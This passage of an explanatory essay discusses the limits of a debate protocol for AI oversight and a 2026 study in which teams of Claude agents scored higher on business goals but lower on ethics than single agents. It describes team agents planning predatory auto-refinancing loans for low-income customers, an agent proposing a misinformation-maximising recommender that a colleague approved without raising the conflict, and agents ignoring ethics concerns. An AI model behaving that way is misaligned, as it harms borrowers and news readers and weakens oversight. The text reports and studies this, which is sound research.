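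If Alice's argument is unstable, she loses even when she is honest and right. The protocol needs stability only to accept true answers, and it limits what she can gain by lying whether or not her argument is stable. It therefore deals with obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and some of the cases that worried Barnes and Christiano remain unsolved.

The guarantee has other limits. It concerns average payoffs, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. The allowance for Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to keep each group of subclaims small. The proof constructs Bob using a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not how to train one. The human judge's answers must also be right, so a bias shared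 by all judges could still lead to a wrong result. According to a July 2026 revision, the definition of stability in the earlier preprint caused an error in the theorem, which three of the researchers found and fixed.

No experiment has yet shown that this works for a safety assessment. The ten papers that share one assumption show why it would be difficult. Bob can say that several subclaims in one group are likely to be wrong together, but when Alice picks one, only that subclaim's probability goes to the next level. Its connection to a claim in another branch could still be lost.

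### Teams that were more effective and less aligned

Instances can also lose a requirement that applies to the whole project. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of agents that had different roles and could communicate. In each of the 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour.

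In ten of these, an AI consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based each case on a real enforcement action by a US federal agency, such as a penalty for discriminatory lending. One AI judge scored the business value of each proposal, and another scored how well it followed the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published guidelines for the model's behaviour. The other two tasks were software projects:

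- A news recommender had to choose 50 articles that would get the most views, but false stories tended to attract more readers. The ethics score depended on the share of misinformation it recommended.
- A hospital program had to decide which patients to treat for sepsis at the lowest average cost, when treating someone cost eight times as much as discharging them. Its ethics score depended on the share of sepsis cases it missed.

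Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on business goals than single agents, on average, but worse on ethics. The difference was especially large when a bank asked how to make more profit from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team planned to find customers in low-income areas and offer them loans that refinanced automatically.

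Refusals explain only part of the gap. Across the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7, and 2.27 points higher without the refusals. Crowdworkers who rated 74 of the proposals also preferred the single agents' ethics, giving them 0.72 on average and the teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The crowdworkers were not ethicists, and their scores agreed only moderately with the AI judge's.

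### Was the division to blame?

The transcripts suggest that dividing the work contributed. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those who only searched the web or calculated finances did not. Single agents, which had the whole problem in context, always considered ethics explicitly. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on language models, almost always without explicit safeguards.

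Poor coordination made this worse. Some consultants ignored emails about ethical concerns and stopped writing to the agents who sent them. In one software team, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues report that adding reviews alone did not close the gap.

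But this account comes from reading transcripts, not from an experiment that changed only how the work was divided. The teams also talked to one another and tried a wider variety of solutions. Varying the size, roles and connections of 90 consultancies made little difference to the scores.

The model mattered much more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the 0-to-1 scale shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 for the consultancies and from 0.154 to 0.007 for the hospital program. In the news task it stayed at 0.142, because single agents and teams improved by the same amount. GPT models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 already scored low for ethics when it worked alone. Dividing the work can therefore contribute to the problem, but not with every model and task. The paper was first titled *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, and the researchers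 later changed "Are" to "Can Be".

Other research also suggests that tests of one instance may not predict how a group behaves. In simulations from *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), groups of individually aligned agents settled into misaligned opinions because they conformed to one another. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse a model's biases, and that these effects don't grow in proportion to group size. Keeping instances separate would prevent some of this, but it would also stop them from correcting one another.

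In an alignment project, the lost requirement might be a rule against tuning a lie detector on the conversations used to test it. The orchestrator has this rule, but an instance told only to improve the detector's score may use every conversation it can find. Researchers could test how much of the problem comes from the briefs by giving two teams the same subtasks and including the rule in every brief for only one team. If that team followed the rule, better briefs would be enough for requirements that someone can state in advance. The orchestrator would still have to look for violations of requirements that nobody thought to write down.
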